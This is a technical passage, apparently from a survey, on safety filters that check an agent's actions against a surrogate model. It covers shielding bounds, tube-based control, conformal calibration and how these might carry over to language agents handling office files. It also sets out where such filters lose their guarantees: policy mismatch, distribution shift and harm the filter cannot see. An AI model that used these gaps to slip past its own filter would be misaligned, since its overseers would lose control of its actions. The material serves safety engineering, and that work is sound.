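*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) builds a filter on this kind of bound and tests it on Atari games. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) extends it to simulated vehicles. The filter simulates the task policy itself, so the only surrogate is a world model, a neural network that learns from camera images and past actions to predict what comes next. The system also learns a backup policy, trained to minimise safety violations.

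At each step the task policy proposes an action, and the filter runs 512 rollouts in the world model that start with that action and let the task policy choose the later ones. Each rollout covers 15 steps, and another network estimates the cost of violations further ahead, which extends the check to 30 steps. If enough of the rollouts are safe, the filter allows the action. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

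The target is a 90% chance of staying safe over the 30 steps. Because the estimate may be wrong by up to ε = 0.09, the filter adds that margin and requires at least 99% of the rollouts to be safe, so at most 5 of the 512 may contain a violation.

#### Theorem 2

Theorem 2 of the 2024 paper gives conditions under which the estimate really is within ε of the truth. It measures model error by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. World models often train by reducing this quantity, and Pinsker's inequality connects it to total variation distance:

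$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

Let n be the number of steps and suppose the divergence is at most α in every state. Each step then adds at most $\sqrt{\alpha/2}$ to the error, so the simulated and real probabilities of staying safe differ by at most $n\sqrt{\alpha/2}$. The theorem reserves half of ε for this, which gives

$$\alpha\le\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2n^2}.$$

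The other half is for sampling. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of safe rollouts among m independent ones is wrong by ε/2 or more with probability at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. To keep this below δ, the filter needs

$$m\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

To keep the error within 0.05 over 30 steps with 99% confidence, the divergence must be at most about 1.4 in a million at every step, and the filter needs about 4,240 rollouts for each proposed action. In total variation distance, the limit on model error is one in 1,200. The 2023 paper gives a sufficient condition for establishing this in environments with discrete states. In a grid world with four actions and four possible next cells, the condition requires about 186 million tries of each action in each cell.

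The published proof has a gap because it compares the two systems' states averaged over all n steps, which can miss a difference between whole paths. For example, if one system always breaks the rule at the last of 30 steps and the other never does, the averages differ by only 1/30, but the probabilities of staying safe differ by 1. Coupling the whole paths fixes the proof and gives the same bound, $n\sqrt{\alpha/2}$.

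#### The theorem covers only one kind of error

Theorem 2 assumes that the same fixed policy runs in both systems, so the KL divergence measures only model error. An engineer who replaced the task policy with a surrogate that needs less compute, but kept the theorem's figures, would have no guarantee. The coupling bound can cover that case, but model error and policy mismatch together would have to stay within the limit of one in 1,200.

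Goodall and Belardinelli describe even the limit on model error as a strong assumption, which may hold only after the system has explored the whole state space well. Their experiments also used 512 rollouts, while the theorem requires 1,309 for 99% confidence at ε = 0.09. With 512, the same formula gives only 75% confidence.

#### Results in Safety Gym

The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a vehicle drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. The baseline was an agent with the same type of world model and a training penalty for violations, but no filter. The table gives averages over five runs for the filter combined with the simplest of three training penalties.

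| Task | Training frames | Violations with filter | Violations, baseline | Return with filter | Return, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.32 | 19.15 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.5 million | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.64 | 15.78 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.87 | 11.23 |

The filtered agents committed 43% to 63% fewer violations and earned lower returns. Some of the difference may arise because the two kinds of agent trained with different penalties. The filter also worked poorly without a penalty. Returns then varied widely, probably because the task policy kept steering toward hazards and the backup kept steering away from them.

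In the earlier Atari tests on five games, the filter cut violations by 21% to 97% compared with the same agent without it, but each game had only one training run. Thousands of violations remained, and the counts do not show whether any particular estimate was within ε of the true value.

### Rare harms and probability ratios

An additive error bound is poorly suited to rare harms. If a filter predicts a risk of 0.0001 and its error may be as large as 0.05, the true risk could be anywhere from zero to 0.0501, about 500 times the prediction. A prediction of zero would give almost the same range.

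Tightening the additive bound soon becomes impractical. If the permitted risk over 20 steps is 0.0002 and the surrogate predicts 0.0001, the mismatch can be at most 0.000005 per step, or one step in 200,000.

A limit on probability ratios works better. Suppose that in every state, the real system's probability of any action and next state is at most $e^{\kappa}$ times the simulated probability. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so every path of H steps is at most $e^{\kappa H}$ times as likely in reality as in simulation. Adding up the harmful paths gives

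$$p\le e^{\kappa H}p_2.$$

With 50 steps and a per-step ratio of $e^{0.02}$, about 1.02, the real risk is at most e ≈ 2.7 times the simulated risk, so a predicted risk of 0.0001 means a real risk below 0.00028. The additive method gives an almost useless bound from the same information, because this ratio allows a total variation distance of nearly 0.02 per step, which adds up to an error of 99 percentage points over 50 steps.

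A bound on the ratio of the deployed policy's action probabilities to the surrogate's is hard to verify, because it must hold for every action that could lead to harm, including actions the surrogate almost never takes. If the surrogate assigns probability zero to a public link and the deployed agent assigns it one in a million, the ratio is infinite, although the total variation distance could be as small as one in a million. Sampling helps little, because even millions of samples may not contain the action. If both policies are language models, an engineer can compute the exact probability of a particular output, but not of every possible harmful output. Many systems also exclude unlikely words when they sample, which sets some of the surrogate's probabilities to exactly zero.

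Mismatch compromises safety only when the surrogate is less likely than the deployed agent to do harm. A designer could therefore make the surrogate take dangerous actions more often than the deployed agent does, but this raises every predicted risk, so the filter blocks more harmless actions.

In their proof, Kearns and Singh applied a ratio bound to ordinary transitions and an additive bound to paths containing a very unlikely transition. That was enough for predicting returns, but in a safety filter the unlikely transitions may be the ones that cause harm.

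### A shield that simulates no policy

Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, avoid policy mismatch by leaving the policy out of the forecast. Their filter, SPICE, checks whether *some* sequence of actions after the proposed one would keep the system safe for the next few steps. It works backwards from the safety rule to a weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition on the present actions that guarantees safety later.

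One of their examples is a car with a speed limit of 1 and a current speed of 0.9. At each step its speed changes by 0.1 times the acceleration, plus an unknown error of at most 0.01. Looking two steps ahead and assuming the worst errors, SPICE obtains two conditions on the accelerations $a_0$ and $a_1$:

$$0.91+0.1a_0\le1,\qquad 0.92+0.1a_0+0.1a_1\le1.$$

If the car can coast but not brake, $a_0$ can be at most 0.8. When the policy proposes an acceleration of 1, the filter reduces it to 0.8.

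The remaining risk comes from the environment model. If the model's error stays within the assumed range with probability at least 1 − δ at each step, the state after t steps is safe with probability at least $(1-\delta)^t$. This is the same product as in the coupling proof, and for a model that stays within range 99% of the time, it falls to $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$ after 100 steps. To guarantee 99% safety over 20 steps, δ must be about 0.0005 or less. The paper's formula for choosing δ, $1-(1-\text{permitted risk})/e^{H-1}$, is wrong, since in this case it would allow a model that fails almost every time.

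The theorem also covers only the steps within one planning horizon. The predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger ends each plan in a terminal safe set, but SPICE's plans can end in any safe state, even one with no safe way to continue. The horizon cannot be very long either, because SPICE uses a linear approximation of its model that is accurate only near the current state.

Anderson and colleagues counted violations during training on ten control tasks. On average, SPICE had 89% fewer than constrained policy optimisation, an established method without a filter, and 73% fewer than a filter that uses a neural network to predict long-term safety. On the mountain car task, SPICE had 6 violations and the neural filter had 2,389. The neural filter did better on three tasks, including a car race where it had 1,047 violations and SPICE had 1,169. Anderson and colleagues suggest that SPICE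 did worse on these tasks because of errors in the linear model and dangers beyond its short horizon.

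## Turning bounded error into a safety margin: tube-based control

The coupling bound is calculated as if the worst happens as soon as the simulated and real runs separate. This is far too pessimistic for a drone, which is usually about as safe one centimetre off its predicted path as exactly on it. Control engineers therefore limit how far the real path can stray from the predicted one, and keep the predicted path at least that far from danger. The tube is the region around the predicted path that the real path never leaves.

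*Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, 2017) gives the textbook version of tube-based control. An unknown disturbance, whose size has a known limit, pushes the system at each step, and the controller needs a plan that respects the system's limits under every possible sequence of disturbances. Checking the sequences one by one soon becomes impractical. If the extreme disturbances at each step are the four corners of a square, a ten-step plan has 4¹⁰, or about a million, extreme sequences. A tube replaces them with a single path and a margin around it.

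### Building a tube

For a linear system, let x be the real state, u the input and w the disturbance. The nominal path z is the path the system would follow under planned inputs v if there were no disturbance:

$$x'=Ax+Bu+w,\qquad z'=Az+Bv.$$

The real input adds a correction that pulls x back toward z, so $u=v+K(x-z)$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the deviation $e=x-z$:

$$e'=(A+BK)e+w.$$

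The plan v has dropped out. The deviation therefore has the same limits under every plan, and an engineer can work them out before the system runs:

1. Set a limit on the disturbance.
2. Choose K so that deviations would shrink to zero if the disturbances stopped.
3. Find an invariant error set S, a set that the deviation cannot leave. If e lies in S, then $(A+BK)e+w$ must also lie in S for every permitted w.
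4. Tighten the constraints. The nominal path must stay far enough inside the state limits that adding any deviation in S does not break them, and the planned inputs must leave room for the correction Ke.
5. At runtime, plan within the tightened limits and apply the corrected input.

Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa (2001), in *Systems with persistent disturbances*, showed that a predictive controller with suitably tightened constraints respects the original limits under all permitted disturbances if it has a solution at the start. The state then converges to the smallest set in which it can remain under those disturbances. Langson, Chryssochoos and colleagues (2004), in *Robust model predictive control using tubes*, built tubes with a correction that can vary over time and between regions of the state space, using computation that grows only linearly with the horizon.

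*Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (Mayne, Seron and Raković, 2005) lets the controller start the nominal path anywhere that keeps the real state inside the tube. Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa had restarted the path from the measured state at every step. With the newer method, once the real state is close enough to its target, the nominal path can stay exactly on the target while the correction handles the disturbances.

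The margin can be large even when the tube's shape is optimised. Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, optimised it for a system with two state variables and disturbances of up to 0.5 in each. Their published correction gains imply that the upper limits on the state variables tighten from 1.85 and 2 to 0.925 and 1, which halves their distance from the target state at zero, and that the input limit tightens from 2.4 to about 1.52.

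### Policy mismatch as a disturbance

Policy mismatch fits into this scheme if the gap between the two policies' actions has a known limit. Suppose the system is

$$x'=1.2x+u,$$

and x must stay between −1 and 1. Without control, any displacement grows by 20% per step. At each step, the deployed policy's action differs from the one in the simulation by some d of at most 0.1. The prediction error then follows $e'=1.2e+d$. If a correction of −0.7 times the deviation is added to the real input, it follows $e'=0.5e+d$ instead.

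| Step | Largest error without correction | Largest error with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 1.29 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 2.60 | 0.20 |

With correction, the error never exceeds 0.2, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. The state limit for the plan therefore tightens from 1 to 0.8. The correction itself can be as large as 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so an input limit of 1 tightens to 0.86. This assumes the mismatch is an external disturbance. If the limit applies to the motor's total input, the mismatch takes up another 0.1, leaving 0.76 for the plan.

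A stronger correction does better here. With a gain of −1.2, the correction cancels each deviation in one step, so the error never exceeds 0.1 and the limits become 0.9 and 0.88. With a gain between 0 and −0.2, the correction is too weak to stop the error from growing.

#### Where the correction comes from

Something has to apply the correction in the example. A filter that can adjust the input can do this, but one that can only allow or block the input applies no correction until its backup takes over.

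The deployed policy may correct itself, however. Write π for the deployed policy and $\hat\pi$ for the surrogate. The difference between their actions has two parts:

$$\pi(x)-\hat\pi(z)=\big[\pi(x)-\hat\pi(x)\big]+\big[\hat\pi(x)-\hat\pi(z)\big].$$

The first bracket is policy mismatch in the strict sense, the difference between the two policies in the same state. The second is the change in the surrogate's action when the state differs. If the surrogate steers toward zero, with $\hat\pi(x)=-0.7x$, the second bracket equals −0.7e, and the error stays within 0.2 without help from the filter. If the surrogate pushes outward, with $\hat\pi(x)=0.3x$, errors grow by 50% per step.

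To rely on this self-correction, a designer must show that the two policies stay within 0.1 of each other at every state in the tube, including states that the surrogate's rollouts never visit. An update to the deployed policy can break this bound. Without evidence that the bound holds, the designer has to use the middle column of the table, where the possible error exceeds the whole permitted range by the seventh step.

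The backup design avoids the problem because it has no policy mismatch. If the backup applies the −0.7 correction, the tube has to cover only disturbances and model error.

### Growth in nonlinear systems

For nonlinear systems, the simplest bound uses Lipschitz constants. Suppose that one step under the same action makes two nearby states at most L times as far apart, and that an action gap of size ε moves the next state by at most $L_u\varepsilon$. If model error adds at most β per step, the prediction error after H steps satisfies

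$$e_H\le L^H e_0+(L_u\varepsilon+\beta)\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}\qquad (L\ne1).$$

For L = 1, the fraction equals H. Rawlings and colleagues use the first term, which describes how an initial gap grows, in their analysis of nonlinear tubes. With L = 1.2, no initial gap, no model error and an action gap of 0.1, the formula gives the 2.6 from the table.

When L is above 1, this Lipschitz bound grows exponentially with H, whereas the coupling bound grew in proportion to H. This is because the Lipschitz bound limits the *distance* between two runs, which an unstable system can amplify, while the coupling bound limits the *probability* that they differ at all.

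A Lipschitz constant measures the size of a response but not its direction, so it can't account for self-correction. If the surrogate's response to its state is −0.7x, the formula adds 0.7 to the growth factor instead of subtracting it. The factor becomes 1.9, and the bound after ten steps is 68, while the true limit is 0.2.

Designers can get a tighter bound by building a correction and measuring how quickly it shrinks deviations. For nonlinear systems, such a correction often has no simple formula, so Rawlings and colleagues use a second predictive controller to steer the real system toward the nominal path. They suggest choosing the tightened limits offline from random simulations. In 100 simulated runs of a chemical reactor, the second controller narrowed the spread of paths as the reactor moved between operating points.

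### When the margin uses up the safe region

A larger mismatch requires a wider tube, which eventually leaves no room for the plan. In the scalar example with a gain of −0.7, a mismatch of at most d produces an error of at most 2d. At d = 0.5, the nominal path can only stay at zero, and for larger d the planning problem is infeasible. If the input limit must also cover the mismatch, the plan has no input left once d reaches about 0.42.

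A loose calculation can rule out every plan even when a safe one exists. Rawlings and colleagues give an example with a position and a speed, both limited to 1, and disturbances of at most 0.1. The exact error set is hard to compute, so they add up the effect of the first N disturbances and enlarge the total to cover the rest. With N = 3, the position margin is 1.57, more than the limit of 1. With N = 4, the margin for the same system and disturbances falls to 0.73, while the true requirement is about 0.55.

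A tube can also be narrower near the start of the plan if the filter has just measured the state exactly, because the prediction error then starts at zero and grows toward its bound. In the scalar example, the state limits for the first three steps become 0.9, 0.85 and about 0.83, and later limits approach 0.8. The filter can therefore accept more starting states.

In systems with several variables, the choice of correction involves a trade-off between accepting as many starting states as possible and keeping the system in the smallest possible region later on. Chisci, Falugi and Zappa (2002) studied this trade-off in *Receding-Horizon Control of Constrained Uncertain Linear Systems with Disturbances*.

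The bound on mismatch often holds only where someone has tested it. For instance, the surrogate and deployed policies may agree within 0.1 at low speed but differ widely at high speed. In *Tube-based model predictive control for nonlinear systems with unstructured uncertainty*, Falugi and Mayne handle a similar difficulty with dynamics that the model leaves out. They replace the missing dynamics with a bounded disturbance and add a constraint on the system's output. A filter designer could likewise add a speed limit to keep the system where the mismatch bound is valid. The tube would then have to satisfy that limit too.

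### FaSTrack: making the real system follow the surrogate

Planning with a realistic model of a vehicle is often too slow, so many planners use a simpler model. FaSTrack (Fast and Safe Tracking) computes how far the real vehicle can be from the simple one. Herbert, Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *FaSTrack* (2017), and Chen, Herbert and colleagues extended it to more kinds of model in a longer paper of the same name (2021).

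Before the vehicle moves, an algorithm solves a two-player game. One player controls the simple model and the disturbances, such as wind, that act on the realistic model, and tries to increase the distance between the two models. The other player controls the realistic model and tries to keep that distance small. The largest distance that can arise when both play optimally is the tracking error bound. The same calculation produces a tracking controller that keeps the vehicle within that distance of the simple model.

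During operation, the planner enlarges every obstacle by this bound and finds a path for the simple model. Any controller may drive the vehicle while it is well inside the bound, but the tracking controller must take over at the boundary.

In one simulation, the simple model was a car that moved at a constant speed of 0.1 and could change its turning rate instantly. The realistic car had limited acceleration and was subject to disturbances. The error bound was 0.065, roughly the distance the simple car covered in two-thirds of a second. The actual error stayed below 0.05 while the tracking controller was active. Computing the bound over a grid of about 55 million points took about 23 hours on a desktop computer. During the drive, planning took 66 milliseconds per step and looking up the correction took 2 milliseconds.

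For a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, the error bound was 0.9 metres. The error stayed within that bound under worst-case wind, but the planner could use only gaps more than 1.8 metres wide. Chen, Herbert and colleagues say their method can directly handle at most five variables, so the calculation was practical only because the quadrotor's equations split into three smaller groups.

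In FaSTrack, the simple model sets the path and a tracking controller makes the real vehicle follow it, whereas a surrogate usually predicts what the deployed system will do. The bound on tracking error assumes that the simple model moves in whatever way is hardest to follow, so engineers can change the planning algorithm without recomputing the bound, as long as the simple model and its speed limits stay the same.

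The real vehicle must be able to keep up with the simple model. If it can't, the error bound grows over time and the guarantee covers only a finite horizon. Chen, Herbert and colleagues calculate such a growing bound for a quadrotor whose simple model can accelerate.

### Recovering after a violation

All these guarantees depend on the assumed bounds. Rawlings and colleagues warn that a robust controller may fail when a disturbance exceeds its bound, and that a system may also need fault detection and a recovery procedure. If an unexpectedly large mismatch pushes the state outside the tightened limits, the filter's planning problem may have no solution when a safe plan is most needed.

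Soft constraints keep the problem solvable by letting the filter exceed a limit by some amount, called slack, which it tries to keep small. Didier and Zeilinger (2024), in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, note that a filter with soft constraints generally loses its theoretical guarantees once the system leaves the permitted region. They build on an earlier method that restores one guarantee, that the system converges back to the safe set from any state in a larger surrounding region. That method first finds the smallest total slack that still leads back to safety, then the smallest change to the proposed action compatible with that slack.

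In the scalar example, this surrounding region extends to x = 4.5. The strongest permitted input is 1, and the mismatch can cancel 0.1 of it. Beyond 4.5, the natural growth of 0.2x exceeds the remaining 0.9, so the system may never return. Between 1 and 4.5 it can always recover, but it has already broken the limit of 1. A temporary violation may be acceptable if a motor briefly runs too hot, but not if a drone hits a wall.

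Solving two optimisation problems at every step is slow. Didier and Zeilinger therefore approximate the result of the slack calculation with an explicit function. The filter can use this function to certify a safe input in a single evaluation. The system may then settle outside the safe set, at a distance that depends on the approximation error. They tested the method on a linear system and on simulated miniature race cars.

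Chen, Chee and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Filter Design for Neural Network Systems via Convex Optimization*, instead use slack variables to certify safety. They model the system with a neural network and treat the model's error as a bounded disturbance. The filter replaces the network with linear upper and lower bounds near a reference path, then searches for a plan with built-in corrections. If every slack variable is zero, the plan is safe for the whole horizon. The method has no terminal safe set, so a certificate at one step does not guarantee that the filter will find another at the next.

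### When the filter cannot see the whole state

The correction depends on measuring how far the system has strayed, and sensors are imperfect. If the measurement of x in the scalar example can be wrong by up to 0.05, the correction responds to that measurement error as well as the real deviation. The error limit then rises from 0.2 to (0.1 + 0.7 × 0.05)/0.5 = 0.27, and the state limit tightens to 0.73 instead of 0.8.

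*Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2022) designs a filter for systems in which some variables have no sensor. A program called an observer estimates the full state from past measurements and inputs. The filter keeps one tube that limits the distance between the true state and the estimate, and another that limits the distance between the estimate and the nominal path. A plan must be safe for every true state that both tubes allow.

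The filter measures these distances with incremental Lyapunov functions, which are chosen so that the corrected system shrinks the distances at every step. In the simulated example, each step carried over 67% of the estimation error bound and 78% of the prediction error bound, then added the effect of new disturbances. Both bounds therefore level off over the filter's 40-step horizon.

The example was a weight on a spring, with a sensor for position but not for speed. The position had to stay within 0.85 of the centre. The weight started at 0.79, already moving outward, and the controller sent a sine wave that didn't take the limit into account. The weight broke the limit immediately without the filter, but stayed within it for all 60 steps with the filter on.

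### What carries over to language agents

A tube requires a distance between states, a limit on the mismatch at each step, and an input that pulls the real system back. The office agent has none of these, though each has possible replacements with different weaknesses.

#### A distance between states

A safety margin requires that every state close enough to a clearly safe one also be safe. Embedding distance is an obvious candidate for measuring closeness, but it doesn't meet this requirement. A neural network turns a description of each state into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how similar the descriptions are. "Anyone in the company can open this folder" and "anyone with the link can open this folder" are nearly identical as text, but only the second exposes the client list. Conversely, two long emails that say the same harmless thing in different words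 may be far apart.

A better candidate is the minimum number of tool calls needed to get from the current state to harm. Each call can reduce this number by at most one. If making a client list public takes at least three calls, the agent cannot do it in two, however badly the surrogate predicts its actions. This margin therefore requires no limit on policy mismatch.

The drawback is that in most offices the agent is already one call away from the harm, because a single call can create a public link. The margin becomes useful if engineers redesign the tools, for example by splitting public sharing into a request and a later confirmation. They also have to count every route to the harm, since a tool that runs arbitrary code may bring the distance back to one call, and a colleague can act without the agent.

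#### A limit on mismatch

A language model that samples its words has no useful worst-case limit on its next action. Rawlings and colleagues describe how control engineers handle disturbances without a limit by requiring the constraints to hold with a chosen probability. If the mismatch exceeds its assumed limit with probability at most δ per step, the tube holds for H steps with probability at least 1 − Hδ. For the office agent's 20 steps and 1% limit, δ can be at most 0.05%. This is almost as strict as the coupling bound, but it is easier to meet if small mismatches don't count. Deciding which mismatches are small still requires a meaningful distance.

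The filter could instead enforce agreement, as FaSTrack does. It would store the rollouts it has approved and compare each real tool call with them. A call that matches an approved rollout in the same state goes ahead, and any other call triggers a new check before it takes effect. If the surrogate and the agent differ on 1% of steps, they differ at least once in about 18% of 20-step tasks. The coupling bound would allow for up to about 18 percentage points of added risk from this mismatch, but with enforcement it mainly leads to extra checks.

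This is probably the most useful of the replacements, but it has weaknesses. Tool calls that contain free text will almost never match exactly, so the filter has to group them by effect. Even an identical agent will sometimes sample a call that appears in no stored rollout, which adds more checks. The new check must also happen while a safe option still exists, and there may not be one halfway through a database migration.

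#### A corrective input

A filter could send the agent a reminder, such as "keep client files internal", whenever the agent strays from the predicted path. Unlike the correction in the scalar example, a reminder doesn't reduce deviations by a known factor, because the agent may misread or ignore it. The reminder also changes the agent's input, so earlier measurements of the mismatch may no longer apply.

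Undoing changes is closer to a real correction. Suppose the agent can misplace at most one file per step, and the filter returns all misplaced files to their proper folders after every fifth step. Then at most five files are out of place at any time, whereas up to 20 could be out of place by the end of the task without the correction. This bound defines an invariant error set, and it holds for any agent that moves at most one file per step.

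Tube-based control helps only if the safety rule leaves room for a margin. If an archive must always have at least 90 of its 100 files in place, the filter can require the planned path to keep 95 in place, which leaves five for error. If a single public client file counts as harm, the filter has no stricter limit to impose. It can revoke the link at the next step, but it cannot take back a copy already downloaded.

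## Measuring the mismatch before deployment

The coupling bound and the tube both start from a figure for the mismatch, and usually someone has to measure it. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the deployed policy, with the filter on, on a random sample of the tasks it will face. Record the state at every step.
2. In each recorded state, ask the surrogate for its action without executing it.
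3. Compare the two actions, and compare the filter's forecast with what actually happened.
4. Reduce each episode (one complete run of a task) to a single result, such as whether the policies ever disagreed. Treat the episodes, not the steps, as independent observations.

The filter must be on during measurement because it changes which situations the agent reaches. If it blocks the agent from sharing a file through a public link, the agent may try to email the file instead, and logs from an unfiltered agent won't contain that situation. The first runs therefore need either a provisional margin that is clearly strict enough or a person who approves each action.

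### Why the surrogate's own runs are not enough

It would be easier to let the surrogate act and check which action the deployed policy would have taken at each step, but this can miss disagreements in situations that only the deployed policy reaches. Suppose both policies are deterministic and act alike for all 20 steps in 99 tasks out of 100. In the other task, the deployed policy opens an old archive at step 3 and the surrogate doesn't. Inside the archive, the two would disagree at each of the 17 remaining steps.

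Runs of either policy show a disagreement in one task out of 100, because both policies follow the same path until they first differ. On the deployed agent's runs, the two disagree on 18 of 2,000 steps, including 17 in states inside the archive. The surrogate's runs contain none of those 17 states, so they may show only one disagreement. A filter that checks every action will have to forecast from those states, using a surrogate that is wrong in each of them.

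### How closely cheap models match deployed agents

Most published measurements of this mismatch come from research on making agents faster. In speculative execution, a smaller model guesses the agent's next action so that the system can prepare it early. In *LEAP*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict the actions of a 32-billion-parameter agent. They tested it in states that the large model had reached on new tasks, and counted a match only if the tool and all its arguments agreed. The small model matched 64% to 75% of actions on four benchmarks, compared with 2% to 25% before training.

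Untrained models do worse in other studies too. *Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on predicting a web agent's next read-only action. The model predicted the exact action 12.5% and 19.8% of the time on two benchmarks, and adding a memory of past runs raised these rates to at most 17.4% and 23.7%. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 55% accuracy.

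If a surrogate differs from the agent on 25% of steps, the coupling bound over 20 steps allows an error of 99.7 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. But exact matching can exaggerate the mismatch. On a customer-service benchmark, the large model in the LEAP study matched its own usual action in only 65.0% of states when it ran again, and the small model matched that same action in 63.7%.

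On that benchmark, the deployed model with its reasoning switched off matched the reasoning version in only 42.5% of states, making it a worse surrogate than the much smaller trained model.

Agreement between the surrogate and the deployed policy on one kind of task is weak evidence of agreement on another. Small models trained on one of two planning benchmarks matched about 75% of actions on that benchmark, but only 23% to 30% on the other.

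Xu and colleagues also show why standard errors should be calculated using whole episodes as the unit. One of their test sets had 99 states from just ten tasks. Treating the states as independent would give a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, while resampling whole tasks gave 6.0.

### Counting episodes without a disagreement

The earlier office agent example had 20 steps and a margin of 0.8 percentage points. If both policies are deterministic and disagree somewhere in a fraction q of episodes, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent episodes is $(1-q)^n$. For q = 0.8%, this chance falls below 5% at n = 373. After 373 episodes without a disagreement, the designer can say with 95% confidence that q is at most 0.8%.

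In an episode without a disagreement, the surrogate would have followed the same path as the agent. Their average probabilities of harm in the real environment therefore differ by at most q. The designer doesn't need the H(a+b) bound for this, because each episode already covers all 20 steps.

This uses up the whole margin, so the simulator and the judge would have to be perfect. If policy mismatch can have only 0.32 points, half of what remained after sampling and judging errors, the designer needs 935 clean episodes. Disagreements raise the number further. With k disagreements in n episodes, the upper limit q must satisfy

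$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}q^i(1-q)^{n-i}\le 0.05 .$$

A single disagreement raises the requirement for 0.8% from 373 episodes to 592.

The count is still valid for policies that sample their actions, but it becomes very pessimistic because even two identical policies will often draw different actions.

### A direct test of average harm

Testing the deployed agent directly is a simpler way to bound average harm. If the agent completes 299 independent episodes without harm, its average probability of harm per episode is at most 1% with 95% confidence. This takes fewer episodes than the disagreement test and needs neither a surrogate nor a simulator.

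A test based on outcomes needs someone to label every outcome correctly, including harm that appears only weeks later. The disagreement test, which compares the surrogate's actions with the deployed policy's, needs no harm labels, only a rule for when two actions count as the same. Its result also holds for every definition of harm, so a company that changes its safety rule can keep the old data.

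Both tests risk real harm because they need the deployed agent to act. An agent that leaks files in 1% of tasks, for example, will leak about three times in 299 episodes. Running the tests in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, prevents the damage but reintroduces model error.

A surrogate is therefore worth using for decisions in individual states, but not for an average guarantee alone. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the average risk met the 1% limit even though ten of the tasks were more likely than not to cause a leak. A good surrogate lets the filter block those ten and allow the rest.

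The disagreement test is also an average, so a low rate can hide disagreements on dangerous tasks. A disagreement rate of 0.8% means 8 tasks in 1,000. If 10 of those 1,000 tasks are dangerous, all 8 disagreements could be among them, and the surrogate would be unreliable in most of the cases it was built for.

A partial remedy is to test different kinds of task separately, such as those that involve external sharing. To bound disagreement at 0.8% in each of ten groups, with 95% confidence in all ten bounds at once, the designer needs 660 episodes per group with no disagreements, or 6,600 in total. Each bound still applies only to the average rate within its group.

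### Conformal prediction

Counting works when each episode has a yes-or-no result, but the designer of a drone also wants to know how far its real path strays from the predicted one. Conformal prediction turns a set of measured errors into a threshold that a new error will rarely exceed.

Suppose the drone flies 999 missions, and for each one an engineer records the largest gap between the predicted and actual paths. For a miss rate of 1%, the engineer sorts the gaps and takes the one with rank

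$$\lceil (999+1)\times(1-0.01)\rceil = 990.$$

If the 990th smallest of 999 recorded gaps is 0.6 metres, the filter uses that as its threshold and keeps every predicted path at least 0.6 metres from obstacles. The next mission's gap is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks among the old and new gaps, so it stays within the threshold with probability at least 99%. This holds however crude the surrogate is, but a worse surrogate produces a larger threshold. With fewer than 99 missions, the required rank is higher than the number of recorded gaps, so there is no finite threshold.

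The 99% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With any one set of 999, the designer can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 1.6%. To be 95% confident that it is below 1%, the designer should take the 995th smallest gap.

#### What exchangeability demands

The argument about ranks requires exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely. Independent missions from one unchanging distribution satisfy this. Exchangeability fails if the engineer calibrates in calm weather and the drone flies in wind, or if the surrogate was trained on the calibration missions.

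A safety margin calibrated on recorded prediction errors can also fail because using it changes those errors. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. Suppose a car keeps 2 metres from a pedestrian's predicted path, and the recorded errors suggest that 1 metre would be enough. With the smaller margin, the car drives closer, the pedestrian reacts differently, and the old errors no longer apply. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) studies the same effect among interacting robots.

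Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues start with a margin large enough to be safe, then collect data and reduce the margin in stages. Before each change, they add an allowance for how much the new plan could alter the pedestrian's path. This requires a known limit on how strongly pedestrians respond to the car. Their formula for 95% confidence in the calibration also requires many runs when the permitted miss rate is low. At 1%, it gives no threshold with fewer than about 15,000 runs.

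Adaptive conformal methods, which move the threshold as new errors arrive, can do without exchangeability but control only the long-run average.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

Coverage is the probability that a new error stays within the threshold. If the distribution of errors shifts by at most ε in total variation distance, coverage falls by at most ε, because that distance limits the change in the probability of any event. With a shift of 0.8%, a threshold built for 99% coverage still provides at least 98.2%.

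*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) restores the target by calibrating for a stricter miss rate, δ − ε, instead of the permitted rate δ. In the drone example, δ is 1% and ε is 0.8%, so the designer takes the 998th smallest of the 999 gaps, and the minimum number of missions rises from 99 to 499. If ε is at least as large as δ, no amount of data gives a finite threshold.

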